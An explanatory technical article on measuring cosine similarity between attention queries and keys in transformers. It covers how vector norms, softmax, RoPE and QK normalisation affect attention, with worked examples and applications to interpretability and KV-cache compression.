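# Cosine similarity between attention queries and keys: measuring it, choosing a baseline, and knowing when magnitude matters

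## How a query and a key produce attention

Query–key cosine similarity measures how closely a query vector and a key vector point in the same direction, on a scale from -1 to 1. Both vectors come from a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and moves information between them through attention heads. Each head computes a query and a key for every token. It then compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones to determine how much information to take from each. Researchers who want to know why a head drew on one token and not another often report the cosine between the query and the key. The head itself uses the dot product, which depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angle between them.

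*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a translation model built from such heads. Most language models still use the same arithmetic inside each head, with some additions.

### From the residual stream to queries, keys and values

The model keeps a vector (here, a list of numbers) for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model learned for that token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

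A head works with much shorter vectors. It takes the stream vector x of a token and multiplies it by three matrices that the model learned in training:

q = W_Q x,  k = W_K x,  v = W_V x

Each attention head has its own three matrices, which it applies to every token. Multiplying a token's vector x by these matrices gives the token's query q, key k and value v. Each coordinate of q, k or v is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, with one row of the corresponding matrix supplying the weights. The number of coordinates in a query or key is the head dimension, d, which is often 64 or 128. The main model of Vaswani and colleagues represented each token as a vector of 512 numbers and had eight heads in each attention layer, each with d = 64.

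*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, in which the query represents the information a position seeks, the key represents what a position offers, and the value is the content itself. The arithmetic does not enforce this interpretation. Because W_Q and W_K are separate matrices, a token's query and its own key can point in quite different directions, and a close match between one token's query and another's key does not mean that the two tokens are similar. For example, some heads attend from verbs to their subjects, although a verb is not especially similar to its subject.

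Queries and keys determine only which tokens a head reads from. The information it carries over from those tokens depends on the values, and Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. Attention routing, meaning which earlier tokens a head reads from and why, therefore depends on W_Q, W_K and the stream vectors they multiply.

### From the dot product to attention weights

The dot product of a query and a key multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

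q · k = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + q_d k_d

In a model that writes text from left to right, a mask excludes all later tokens, so each query meets only the key of its own token and those of earlier ones. The head divides every dot product by the square root of d, and the result is the attention score:

score = (q · k) / √d

The dot product is divided by √d because its spread tends to grow with the head dimension d. If the coordinates of q and k are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, each product qᵢkᵢ also has mean 0 and variance 1. The products are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the dot product has variance d and standard deviation √d. That is 8 for a head with 64 coordinates and about 11 for one with 128. Dividing by √d brings the standard deviation back to 1 for any d.

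The size of the scores matters because of the next step, the softmax. This function turns the scores of one query into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

weight of key j = exp(score of key j) / sum of exp(score) over all keys

The softmax exponentiates its inputs, so a modest gap between dot products can become a large gap between attention weights. If two keys' dot products with a query differ by 8, the softmax without the division by √d would give them 99.97% and 0.03% of the attention. With d = 64, the division shrinks the gap to 1, and the weights become 73% and 27%. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that in larger heads the undivided products push the softmax into a region where its gradients, which the network learns from, almost vanish.

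The assumption of independent coordinates is an idealisation that fits a freshly initialised model better than a trained one. Queries and keys can grow longer during training, as Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, but √d stays the same. Dividing by √d therefore gives the scores a sensible scale at the start of training but doesn't guarantee their size in a trained model.

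The softmax also depends only on the differences between a query's scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because the extra factor exp(5) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Whether a score of 3 is high or low therefore depends on the other keys' scores for the same query. The head then sums the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream of the token that supplied the query.

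### Length and direction in one score

The norm of a vector, written ‖q‖, is its ordinary Euclidean length: square the coordinates, add them and take the square root. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by both norms. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. Moving the norms to the other side of that definition gives

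q · k = ‖q‖ × ‖k‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between query and key. The identity is exact, and it holds for every head that scores by dot products. A cosine keeps the third factor and discards the first two.

What the discarded factors do becomes visible when a single query meets two keys, A and B. In the ratio of their attention weights the softmax total cancels, which leaves

weight of A / weight of B = exp[ (‖q‖ / √d) × (‖k_A‖ cos θ_A − ‖k_B‖ cos θ_B) ]

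The sign of the second bracket, which does not contain the query norm, determines which key receives more attention. Lengthening the query multiplies every gap between scores by the same factor, which gives the top key more weight but does not change the order of the keys. The weights approach equality as the query norm approaches zero, and the top key's weight approaches 1 as the norm grows without limit, unless keys tie for the top score. Tao and colleagues describe the query norm as an inverse temperature, a term from physics for a quantity that sharpens a distribution as it rises. *Norm×Direction*, a 2025 paper on attention in vision models, proves that under softmax attention a larger query norm lowers the entropy of the weights, a measure of how widely they spread.

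*QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order of the keys depends on the product ‖k‖ cos θ. This product is the length of the key's projection onto the line through the query, with a minus sign if the projection falls on the opposite side of the origin from the query. A long key at a moderate angle can therefore have a larger projection than a short key that points exactly along the query.

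Govindarajan and colleagues add that long keys tend to attract attention from queries in general, which is true on average for queries spread evenly in all directions. For a single query and key, though, extra key length lowers the score if the cosine is negative and has no effect if it is zero. The cosine alone ranks keys in the order the head uses only if they all have the same norm, and the keys of trained models generally don't.

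### A two-dimensional example

Cosine similarity and attention can rank keys differently, even in two dimensions. Suppose d = 2, the query is (2, 0), and the two keys are A = (1, 0) and B = (3, 3).

| Key | Norm | Cosine with query | Dot product | Attention score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 6% |
| B = (3, 3) | 4.24 | 0.71 | 6 | 4.24 | 94% |

Key A points in the same direction as the query, so it has the highest possible cosine similarity. Key B is 45 degrees away from the query but receives about 94% of the attention, because its projection onto the query's direction is 3 units long and A's is 1. Ranking the two keys by cosine would put A first, even though the head attends mostly to B.

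Changing the length of the query changes how much attention each key receives, but not which key receives more. B receives 80% of the attention with the query (1, 0) and 99.7% with (4, 0), although both cosines stay the same. Changing the length of a key can change the order. With the original query, shrinking B to (0.5, 0.5) leaves its direction and cosine unchanged, but A then receives 67%. With B back at its original length, reversing the query to (-2, 0) makes both cosines negative, so B's length counts against it and its share drops to 6%.

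Applying the softmax to the cosines, 1 and 0.71, instead of the scores puts A first, but with only 57% of the attention. Cosines range from -1 to 1, so they cannot differ enough to produce a sharp preference. A head that used them would need to scale them up to focus on anything.

Nor does the dot product measure closeness in the everyday sense. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook, arrive at it by starting from squared distance:

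−½‖q − k‖² = q · k − ½‖k‖² − ½‖q‖²

The last term is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. They then drop the ‖k‖² term as well, arguing that normalisation often keeps the norms of keys nearly constant. In the example, the norms are far from constant, so dropping the term changes which key gets more weight. Key A lies at distance 1 from the query and B at distance 3.2, so the full expression would give A about 99% of the weight. Cosine also favours A, but the dot product favours B.

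### Features of current models that affect the comparison

The arithmetic so far does not depend on word order. Before taking the dot product, many models encode word order with RoPE (rotary position embedding), which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position.

Some models, such as OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, use QK normalisation, which rescales queries and keys to a fixed length, then applies learned adjustments shared by all tokens before the dot product. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) proposed an early version that replaces the division by √d with a learned multiplier.

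While it generates text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache and reuses them for each new token. The cache takes up a lot of memory in long texts, so engineers have a reason to look for keys they can discard.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. A widely discussed explanation, reported by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, is that attention weights must sum to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no key is relevant to the query.

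### Why researchers compare queries with keys

Attention weights show where a head attended but not why. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and breaks off a sentence later after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". An earlier analysis had traced this output to the "Sally" token in the prompt, which explains only that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". To find out why it attended to that token rather than another, Kamath and colleagues had to examine what the query and the key contained.

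Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) object in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the dot product is a single number and conceals how the two tokens interact. The same objection applies to cosine similarity, but the dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths. A dot product of 40 might come from two long vectors that are barely aligned or two shorter ones that are closely aligned, and it could be large in one head and ordinary in another. Cosine similarity ignores length, always lies between −1 and 1, and can be read much like a correlation coefficient, so it is easy to plot many heads, layers and models on one axis.

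*Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) uses it in this way for Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral 3, which have about eight billion parameters each. On an input of 8,192 tokens, the study compares the last 256 queries of one head with 7,935 earlier keys, in four layers of each model. It leaves out the first token because it is an attention sink, and plots the norms of queries and keys separately. *KeyDiff* (2025) proposes a similarity-based rule for dropping keys from a full KV cache and supports its argument by measuring the angles between queries and keys.

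In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) measured both length and direction in a small protein model that nearly always predicts the amino acid methionine at the start of a sequence. One head in the model's last layer produces this prediction by attending to a marker that precedes the sequence. The marker's key is effectively the same wherever the masked position lies, so the difference between the first position and the others must come from the query. A query's norm cannot change how that query ranks the keys, but it does affect how much attention the marker receives, so it matters when comparing queries from different positions. Jedryszek and Crook split the score into norm and direction within groups of coordinates that RoPE rotates at different speeds. In the fast-rotating group that contributed most, both the query's length and its angle to the key changed with position,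 and cosine similarity would have captured only the change in angle. In slower groups, the effect came mainly from the angle.

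## Choosing between cosine, dot product and attention weight

Jedryszek and Crook recorded the lengths of their vectors as well as the angles, so they could tell which had changed. Researchers who report a single number for each pair of tokens have to choose the measure that fits their question.

Cosine similarity suits questions about direction alone, such as whether a head's queries and keys line up more closely in one layer than in another. Either the dot product or the attention score is suitable for finding how a head ranks several keys for the same query, since the two differ only by the constant factor √d. The attention weight is the right measure of how much attention a token received in a particular text.

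The example below has a query of norm 15, a head dimension of 128 and four keys. The last column gives the Euclidean distance between the query and each key, which some accounts of attention use to measure closeness.

| Key | Norm | Cosine | Norm × cosine | Attention score | Attention weight | Distance from query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 3.98 | 21% | 15.3 |
| B | 20 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 5.30 | 79% | 22.5 |
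| C | 10 | −0.10 | −1.0 | −1.33 | 0.10% | 18.8 |
| D | 20 | −0.08 | −1.6 | −2.12 | 0.05% | 25.9 |

By cosine the order is A, B, D, C. By attention it is B, A, C, D, and by distance A, C, B, D.

A key's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other keys. If the text contained another 1,000 keys with a score of 0, B's weight would fall from 79% to 16% and A's from 21% to 4%, even though A, B and the query were unchanged. B would still receive 3.8 times as much weight as A, because that ratio depends only on the difference between their scores. Score differences are therefore more reliable than weights for comparing texts of different lengths. Raw scores are unreliable for comparing queries, because a score affects the weights only relative to the other scores for the same query.

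### When length reverses the ranking

Suppose that key A has a higher cosine with the query than key B. B still receives more attention whenever its norm times its cosine is the larger product. If both cosines are positive, this condition becomes

‖k_B‖ / ‖k_A‖ > cos θ_A / cos θ_B

B has the larger dot product if the ratio of B's length to A's is greater than the ratio of A's cosine to B's. In the table, these ratios are 2 and 1.5.

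Because the condition compares ratios, the same gap in cosine can be easy or hard for a difference in key length to reverse. Cosines of 0.82 and 0.80 have a ratio of 1.025, so the key with the lower cosine has the larger dot product if it is 3% longer. Cosines of 0.06 and 0.04 have a ratio of 1.5, so that key must be more than 50% longer.

If one key's cosine with the query is positive and another's is negative, the key with the positive cosine receives more attention, whatever their lengths. If both cosines are negative, the key with the lower cosine can receive more attention only if it is shorter. For example, key C points further away from the query than key D, but C is half as long, so its score is less negative and it receives about twice as much attention as D.

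### Do longer keys attract more attention?

If two keys both have a cosine of −0.5 with a query of norm 15, again with d = 128, a key of norm 10 scores −6.6 and a key of norm 20 scores −13.3. The shorter key receives about 750 times as much attention. With a cosine of +0.5, the longer key would receive more attention by the same factor.

A key with a large norm contributes more attention only under queries that have a positive cosine with it. Dehghankar and Asudeh (2026) overstate this in *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem*, where they write that such a key contributes more attention under any query that is not orthogonal to it.

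The weaker statement by Govindarajan and colleagues, that long keys attract more attention from evenly spread queries, still holds because a longer key gains more from queries that point toward it than it loses from queries that point away, which already gave it little attention. For example, a key that scores +2 for half of the queries and −2 for the other half, against 99 other keys that always score 0, receives 6.9% of the attention from the first half and 0.1% from the second, an average of 3.5%. Doubling its length changes the scores to +4 and −4 and the weights to 35.5% and 0.02%, so the average rises to 17.8%.

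Real queries, however, are not evenly spread. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* reports, for example, that the average query and the average key in Llama 3.1 8B point in largely opposite directions. In a head where this happens, making a key longer can reduce the attention it gets from most queries. Anyone claiming that a token attracts attention because its key is long should first check the sign of its cosines.

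### From a cosine gap to a ratio of attention weights

For two keys of equal norm, a gap in cosine converts directly into a ratio of attention weights:

weight of A / weight of B = exp[ R² × (cos θ_A − cos θ_B) ], where R² = ‖q‖‖k‖ / √d

R² is the score the query and key would have if they pointed in exactly the same direction. (The symbol comes from the theoretical literature, and the square doesn't matter here.) *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* reports typical query and key norms of 15 to 20 for heads with d = 128, which gives an R² between 20 and 35. The table shows how many times more attention the better-aligned key then receives.

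| Norm of query and of keys (d = 128) | R² | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 14 |
| 15 | 19.9 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 390 |
| 20 | 35.4 | 5.9 | 34 | 40,000 |

A cosine gap of 0.1 would look negligible on a plot from −1 to 1, but at typical norms it multiplies the attention by 7 to 34. Attention can therefore be very concentrated even when cosines are small. Suppose one key has a cosine of 0.3 with the query and 999 others have a cosine of 0. If the query and all the keys have norms of 20, that one key receives 98% of the attention. With norms of 15 it receives 28%, and with norms of 10 only 1.4%, even though the cosines haven't changed.

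So the norms determine whether a cosine of 0.3 is weak or strong. A paper that reports cosines can make them interpretable by adding one number, the typical R², for each head.

### How far small cosines limit attention

If no query aligns closely with any key, it seems that no single token could take a large share of the attention. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* turns this intuition into a bound. Suppose that every cosine between a query and the n keys lies between a and b, where a is negative and b positive, and let R² now stand for the largest query norm times the largest key norm, divided by √d. Every score then lies between aR² and bR². One token contributes at most exp(bR²) to the softmax total, and the total is at least n × exp(aR²), so

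share of one token ≤ exp[ (b − a) R² ] / n

In most cases, the cosines in the three models measured in the paper span a range (b − a) of about 0.6, which gives an exponent of about 0.6 R². With R² = 20 and a text of n = 8,192 tokens, the bound is e¹² / 8,192, or about 20. A share can't exceed 1, so this bound restricts nothing. It would restrict the share only if (b − a)R² were below the natural logarithm of n, which is 9.0 here. That would take an R² below 15, a range of cosines narrower than 0.45, or a text of more than 163,000 tokens.

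A slightly more careful count gives a share below 1. If one key has cosine b and all the others have cosine a, that key's share of the attention is 1 / [1 + (n − 1) exp(−(b − a)R²)]. For the same values this is 95%, so a head whose cosines all lie within a band 0.6 wide could still give one token nearly all of its attention.

The proof requires every cosine to lie between a and b, but the paper sets its empirical a and b at the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles of the measured cosines, after excluding the first token. In a text of 8,192 tokens, an average of about eight keys per query therefore lie above b, and these are the keys most likely to receive a large share of the attention.

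The bound is a step towards a theorem about compressing the KV cache. The theorem covers methods that choose which tokens to keep, and how to weight them, before the query is known. For any given query, they must reproduce the head's output to within an error ε with probability at least two thirds. Earlier worst-case results required a number of tokens that grows like exp(R²). If cosines stay between a and b, and b − a is at most (1 + b)/2, a uniformly random sample of about exp[(b − a)R²] tokens is enough, and no method of this kind can do much better in the worst case. For wider ranges, a similar result holds for importance sampling, which keeps a token with a probability that depends on the most attention it could ever receive.

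The reduction is large, from e²⁰ (485 million) to e¹² (163,000) at an R² of 20, but it still doesn't help with a text of 8,192 tokens. The sampling procedure in the proof also multiplies the number of samples by 96/ε², so even a loose error of 0.5 would require about 62 million samples, and the procedure keeps every token. Random sampling works fairly well in practice, and the paper offers the theorem as part of the explanation. At these norms, though, the guarantee is too weak to explain this on its own, and the paper leaves open whether real caches have other structure that makes them easier to compress.

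The proof that fewer tokens would not suffice is more informative about cosine. It uses groups of identical keys and one query per group, with all cosines in the permitted range. Each query has a cosine of b with the keys in its own group and close to a with the rest. Even when b is small, each query gives at least 15/16 of its attention to its own group. All the keys have the same length, so this concentration comes entirely from differences between small cosines.

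### How much key norms vary in trained models

Reversals require keys with different norms, which trained models have. Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, measured key norms in nine GPT-2 and Pythia models (about 100 million to 2.8 billion parameters) on 150 passages of 128 tokens. Averaged over each model's layers, the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) ranged from 0.15 in GPT-2 small to 0.31 in GPT-2 XL. The lowest value in any single layer was 0.114. Keys with independent random coordinates would have a coefficient of only 0.088 in heads with 64 coordinates.

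A key one standard deviation longer than average is 1.35 times the length of a key one standard deviation shorter than average if the coefficient of variation is 0.15, and 1.9 times if it is 0.31. By the condition above, if both cosines are positive, the shorter key's cosine must be larger by at least the same factor for it to receive more attention. Such ratios are common among small cosines, but so are larger ones, so norm variation of this size will reverse many close comparisons without changing the clear ones.

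Dehghankar and Asudeh report far greater variation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In a single run, they recorded keys at 193 token positions across 28 layers, with four sets of keys per layer. The key norms ranged from 0.37 to 923, with a mean of 40, a standard deviation of 100 and a coefficient of variation of 2.5. But these figures pool the whole model, and a head only compares keys within one layer and one set. Most of the spread is between layers, whose average norms differ by a factor of 17. Average norms differ by a factor of 2.5 between the four sets and 1.4 between token positions, with peaks at the first few tokens.

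The factor of 1.4 comes closest to the variation that can reorder keys for a query, but it is an average over all layers and heads and may hide larger differences within some of them. The factor of 17 means that the same dot product can be ordinary in one layer and extreme in another, so a chart of raw dot products across layers would mostly show differences in the norms.

Variation in norms does not prove that a model uses them, and the KeyDiff paper, for one, treats norms as a minor factor when choosing which keys to drop. Tao and colleagues tested whether norms matter in a language model with 190 million parameters by giving each key the norm of the key at the same position in another text, without changing its direction. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by 0.188, so the average probability it gave to the correct token fell by about 17%.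 Swapping the norms of queries instead raised the loss by only 0.017.

Those swaps used one norm for all twelve heads together. When Tao and colleagues swapped norms separately in each head, the loss rose by 0.769 for keys and 0.176 for queries. The swap itself changes no angle between a query and a key, so cosines measured just before and after it would be the same, even though the model performed much worse.

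In a model with QK normalisation, swapping the joint norms had no measurable effect on loss (0.00012), as expected. But this model normalised its twelve heads together as one long vector, so the length of each head's part could still vary. Swapping norms head by head raised the loss by 0.628. The experiment covers only one small model of each type, but it is direct evidence that heads use information carried by key length.

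### Attention as weighting by distance

Balasubramanian calls the dot product "blind to key magnitude", while Dehghankar and Asudeh stress that scores scale with the key's length. The two papers compare the dot product with different things.

Balasubramanian starts from squared distance. Suppose a head must spread its attention as evenly as possible while keeping the average squared distance between the query and the keys it draws on fixed. Each key then gets a weight proportional to exp(−β × squared distance), for some positive constant β. With the right β, these weights match ordinary attention weights except for the ‖k‖² term, which penalises long keys and which Zhang and colleagues dropped. "Blind" refers to the absence of that term.

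The dot product is sensitive to length in the ordinary sense, because doubling a key doubles its score. Balasubramanian also remarks that the score discards the information in key norms, but this does not follow, and the swapping experiment by Tao and colleagues contradicts it.

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives an exact identity that accommodates both observations. Up to a factor that is the same for every key and cancels in the softmax,

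exp(q · k / √d) = exp(−‖q − k‖² / 2√d) × exp(‖k‖² / 2√d)

The first factor on the right is largest for keys close to the query and falls off with distance as a Gaussian. The second is larger for longer keys, regardless of the query. Chedid interprets it as a prior, the weight a key has before taking the query into account as evidence. Dot-product attention is therefore distance-based attention with a built-in preference for long keys.

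A shorter key can still receive more weight despite that preference. In the earlier example, two keys of norm 10 and 20 each had a cosine of −0.5 with a query of norm 15. The prior favours the longer key by a factor of about 570,000, but that key is also much further from the query, so the distance factor favours the shorter one by about 430 million. Dividing the second number by the first gives the factor of 750 in favour of the shorter key.

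Chedid chose this prior to make the identity exact, so the identity helps interpret the formula but is not evidence that trained models reason this way. The extra factor makes distance an unreliable substitute for the attention score. Balasubramanian proves that no choice of W_Q and W_K turns the dot product into a squared-distance score, so training cannot remove the difference. For example, when the query is zero, every dot product is zero, but the squared distances still differ from key to key.

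### Searching by cosine and by dot product

The same choice of measure arises when software has to find the few keys in a long KV cache that matter for a query without computing every score. Methods for this borrow from vector search. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) separates maximum cosine similarity search, which returns the stored vectors with the highest cosines, from maximum inner product search, which returns those with the largest dot products. Cosine search is a special case of inner product search, because when all stored vectors are scaled to length 1, the vectors with the largest dot products also have the highest cosines. An exact cosine search over a KV cache therefore returns the keys that would have the highest attention scores if all keys had the same norm, and these can differ from the keys that score highest in the actual head.

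A cosine search selects the keys inside a cone around the query, while a dot-product search selects the keys beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the query. A short key near the middle of the cone may not reach the boundary, and a long key outside the cone may lie well past it. Of the four keys in the table, a cosine search ranks A first and a dot-product search ranks B first. *Asymmetric LSH (ALSH) for Sublinear Time Maximum Inner Product Search (MIPS)* (2014) notes that searching for the nearest vectors is also equivalent to searching for the largest dot products if all stored vectors have the same norm.

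The difference can be large in practice. *Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search* (2019) found that, in four collections of music, word and image vectors, the longest 5% of vectors made up between 87.5% and 100% of the top ten results by dot product. A longer vector has only a modest advantage in a single comparison (a 56% chance of the larger dot product in one of the study's examples), but a top result has to beat every other vector, so the advantage grows with the size of the collection. Attention keys may behave differently. The study's analysis considers only dot products that are zero or positive, and in a head where most cosines are negative, a longer key would often have a lower dot product.

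Dehghankar and Asudeh conclude that an index for a KV cache should keep the keys at their original lengths. Their system, Louver, returns all keys whose dot product with the query exceeds a threshold. On long question-answering tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and a budget of 15% of the tokens, its average accuracy score was 38.9, compared with 25.1 to 26.2 for three earlier systems. Those systems also use approximate search and fetch a fixed number of tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of normalising the keys.

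Key length also matters when software compares keys with one another to remove near-duplicates. A key and a copy three times as long have a cosine similarity of 1, but their scores for any query differ by a factor of three. *DensityKV* (2026), a method for compressing the cache of video-generating models, uses squared Euclidean distance between keys for this reason. This is sound because two keys' scores for a query q can differ by at most ‖q‖/√d times the Euclidean distance between them, while cosine distance gives no such limit.

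Cosine has done better than the dot product in one setting, where keys are selected for many queries at once while a model reads a long prompt in chunks. *QUOKA* (Jones, Park and colleagues, 2026) scores every key against a sample of the queries, ranks each key by its highest score, and keeps the top-ranked keys. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, selecting keys by cosine worked more than 10% better than selecting them by dot product.

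A query's norm doesn't affect how that query ranks the keys, but it does matter when scores from several queries are pooled. Suppose two keys each have a norm of 10. One has a cosine of 0.1 with a query of norm 20, and the other has a cosine of 0.3 with a query of norm 5. The dot products are 20 and 15, so the weaker match ranks higher because its query has a larger norm. Dividing each score by its query's norm would correct this and still rank the keys for each query exactly as the head does. Cosine also divides by the key norm. The RULER comparison changes both at once, so it does not show that the key norm was unnecessary.

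## Recording the vectors: position encoding and built-in normalisation

A model can change a query and a key several times before taking their dot product. In Qwen 3, for example, a head multiplies the stream vector by W_Q or W_K, rescales the result to a fixed length, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and then applies RoPE. The cosine can depend on the step after which a researcher records the vectors, and only the vectors from the last step produce the attention score.

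*Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* measures cosine similarity at that last point, after normalisation and RoPE. This is also the right point to use for explaining attention weights. You can check the recording by computing the scores from the recorded vectors, applying the softmax and comparing the result with the model's own attention weights. A mismatch means the vectors come from the wrong step or the calculation leaves something out.

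### How RoPE changes the cosine

RoPE treats the d coordinates of a query or key as d/2 pairs. Each pair is a point in a plane, and RoPE rotates it around the origin by the token's position multiplied by a fixed frequency. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, give the standard frequencies. Counting pairs from 0, pair f turns by this many radians per token:

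ω_f = base^(−2f/d)

The base is usually 10,000, but Llama 3 uses 500,000. The first pair turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token, and the last by roughly 1/base radians. With a base of 10,000 and d = 128, 50 of the 64 pairs complete at least one full turn over 8,192 tokens, and even the slowest turns by 54 degrees.

A rotation does not change the length of a pair, so the norms of the whole query and key stay the same. The dot product changes because a query and a key at different positions turn by different amounts. Pair f contributes

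‖q_f‖ × ‖k_f‖ × cos(φ_f + ω_f Δ)

where ‖q_f‖ and ‖k_f‖ are the lengths of the pair in the query and in the key, φ_f is the angle between them before rotation, and Δ is the number of tokens from the key to the query. Moving both tokens 100 places along the text turns both by the same extra angle, so the dot product and the cosine depend only on the distance between them.

With d = 4 and a base of 10,000, the two pairs have frequencies of 1 and 0.01. If the query and key are both (1, 0, 1, 0), their cosine is 1 before rotation. With the key at position 0 and the query at position 3, rotation leaves the key unchanged and turns the query into (−0.99, 0.14, 1.00, 0.03). Both norms are still √2, but the dot product falls from 2 to 0.01 and the cosine from 1 to 0.005.

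| Distance in tokens | Cosine within the fast pair | Cosine within the slow pair | Overall cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 311 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The overall cosine is the unweighted average of the two columns before it only because both pairs have the same length. If the query and key were both (1, 0, 3, 0), with most of their length in the slow pair, the cosine at a distance of 3 would be 0.80.

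Rotation can also raise a cosine. Suppose every key is (1, 0, 1, 0) and every query is the same vector rotated back by one token position. Each query has a cosine of 0.77 with every key before RoPE, and a cosine of exactly 1 with the previous token's key after RoPE. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with RoPE can use this construction to attend to the previous token as sharply as required, and they found heads in Google's Gemma 7B that closely resemble it.

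As the table shows, the cosine does not have to fall with distance. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced RoPE, lists a weakening dependence between distant tokens among the method's advantages. Barbero and colleagues show that this weakening requires special conditions, such as queries and keys that all equal one constant vector. If the coordinates of the queries and keys are independent Gaussian numbers, the expected score is zero at every distance. Researchers therefore have no standard distance penalty to subtract from a cosine recorded after RoPE.

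### What the cosines before and after RoPE can show

The cosine before RoPE equals the cosine the head would compute if the query and the key were at the same position. It suits questions about content, such as whether a name produces a query that matches an earlier mention of the same name, regardless of how far apart they are. It can't explain why a head attends more to the nearer of two identical mentions, because that difference depends on the rotated vectors.

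Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, splits the score into a content term, which is the score without rotation, and a position term, which is the change caused by rotation. Because RoPE preserves both norms, the cosine can be split the same way. In the example above, the content term is 1 and the position term at a distance of 3 is −0.995.

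Bento also measures how strongly position can affect a head, using only its weights. For distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length, it compares the squared size of the matrix behind the position term with that of the matrix behind the content term, then averages the ratios. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, this average was low for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. Its rank correlation with the strength of induction was between −0.55 and −0.74. Cosines recorded before RoPE are probably most informative in heads like these. The average describes only what a head's weights allow, so a head with a high value may still ignore position in a particular text. With RoPE, a pair can be rescaled in the queries and the change undone in the keys without affecting the attention scores. This rescaling can change the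 cosines, but it doesn't change Bento's measure.

A high cosine before RoPE does not always reflect the content of the two tokens. *TriAttention* (2026), which presents a method for compressing the KV cache, reports that in many heads the queries before rotation point in nearly the same direction as one another, and so do the keys. The paper measures this by dividing the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors, which gives 1 when all the vectors point the same way. In Qwen3 8B the result was about 0.98 on math, code and chat text. In such a head, two unrelated tokens can have nearly the same cosine as two related ones, so a researcher needs to measure the cosine between unrelated tokens before treating a cosine as a content match.

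If queries and keys barely vary, distance should account for much of the attention. To test this, *TriAttention* replaces every query and every key in a head with its average, computes the score at each distance and correlates these predicted scores with the actual ones. The correlation exceeded 0.5 in 53.5% of the heads of Qwen3 8B and 0.7 in 13%. A correlation of 0.7 explains only about half of the variance, although the paper describes these predictions as accurate. The small differences between tokens therefore still matter a good deal in most heads.

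### Splitting a score by frequency

The dot product is a sum over pairs of coordinates, so a researcher can measure how much of an attention score comes from the pairs that rotate quickly and how much from those that rotate slowly. The researcher multiplies the rotated query and key coordinate by coordinate, adds the two products in each pair, and divides each sum by √d. This gives d/2 values, one per pair, that add up to the attention score.

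The main risk is pairing the wrong coordinates. Barbero and colleagues describe pairs of neighbouring coordinates, but *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a layout that pairs the first half of the vector with the second. With d = 128, coordinate 0 then belongs with coordinate 64. The wrong layout still gives the correct total, because it sums the same 128 products, so checking the total cannot confirm the split. A better check is to measure the length of each pair before and after RoPE. The lengths will match at every position only if the pairing is right.

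The same split works for the cosine:

cosine = sum over pairs of w_f × cos(φ_f + ω_f Δ), where w_f = ‖q_f‖‖k_f‖ / (‖q‖‖k‖)

The weights w_f add to 1 if the query and key distribute their length over the pairs in the same proportions, and to less than 1 otherwise. For the query (1, 0, 3, 0) and the key (3, 0, 1, 0), both weights are 0.3, so the cosine cannot exceed 0.6 at any distance. A low cosine can therefore mean that the query and key put their length in different pairs, even if they point the same way within each pair.

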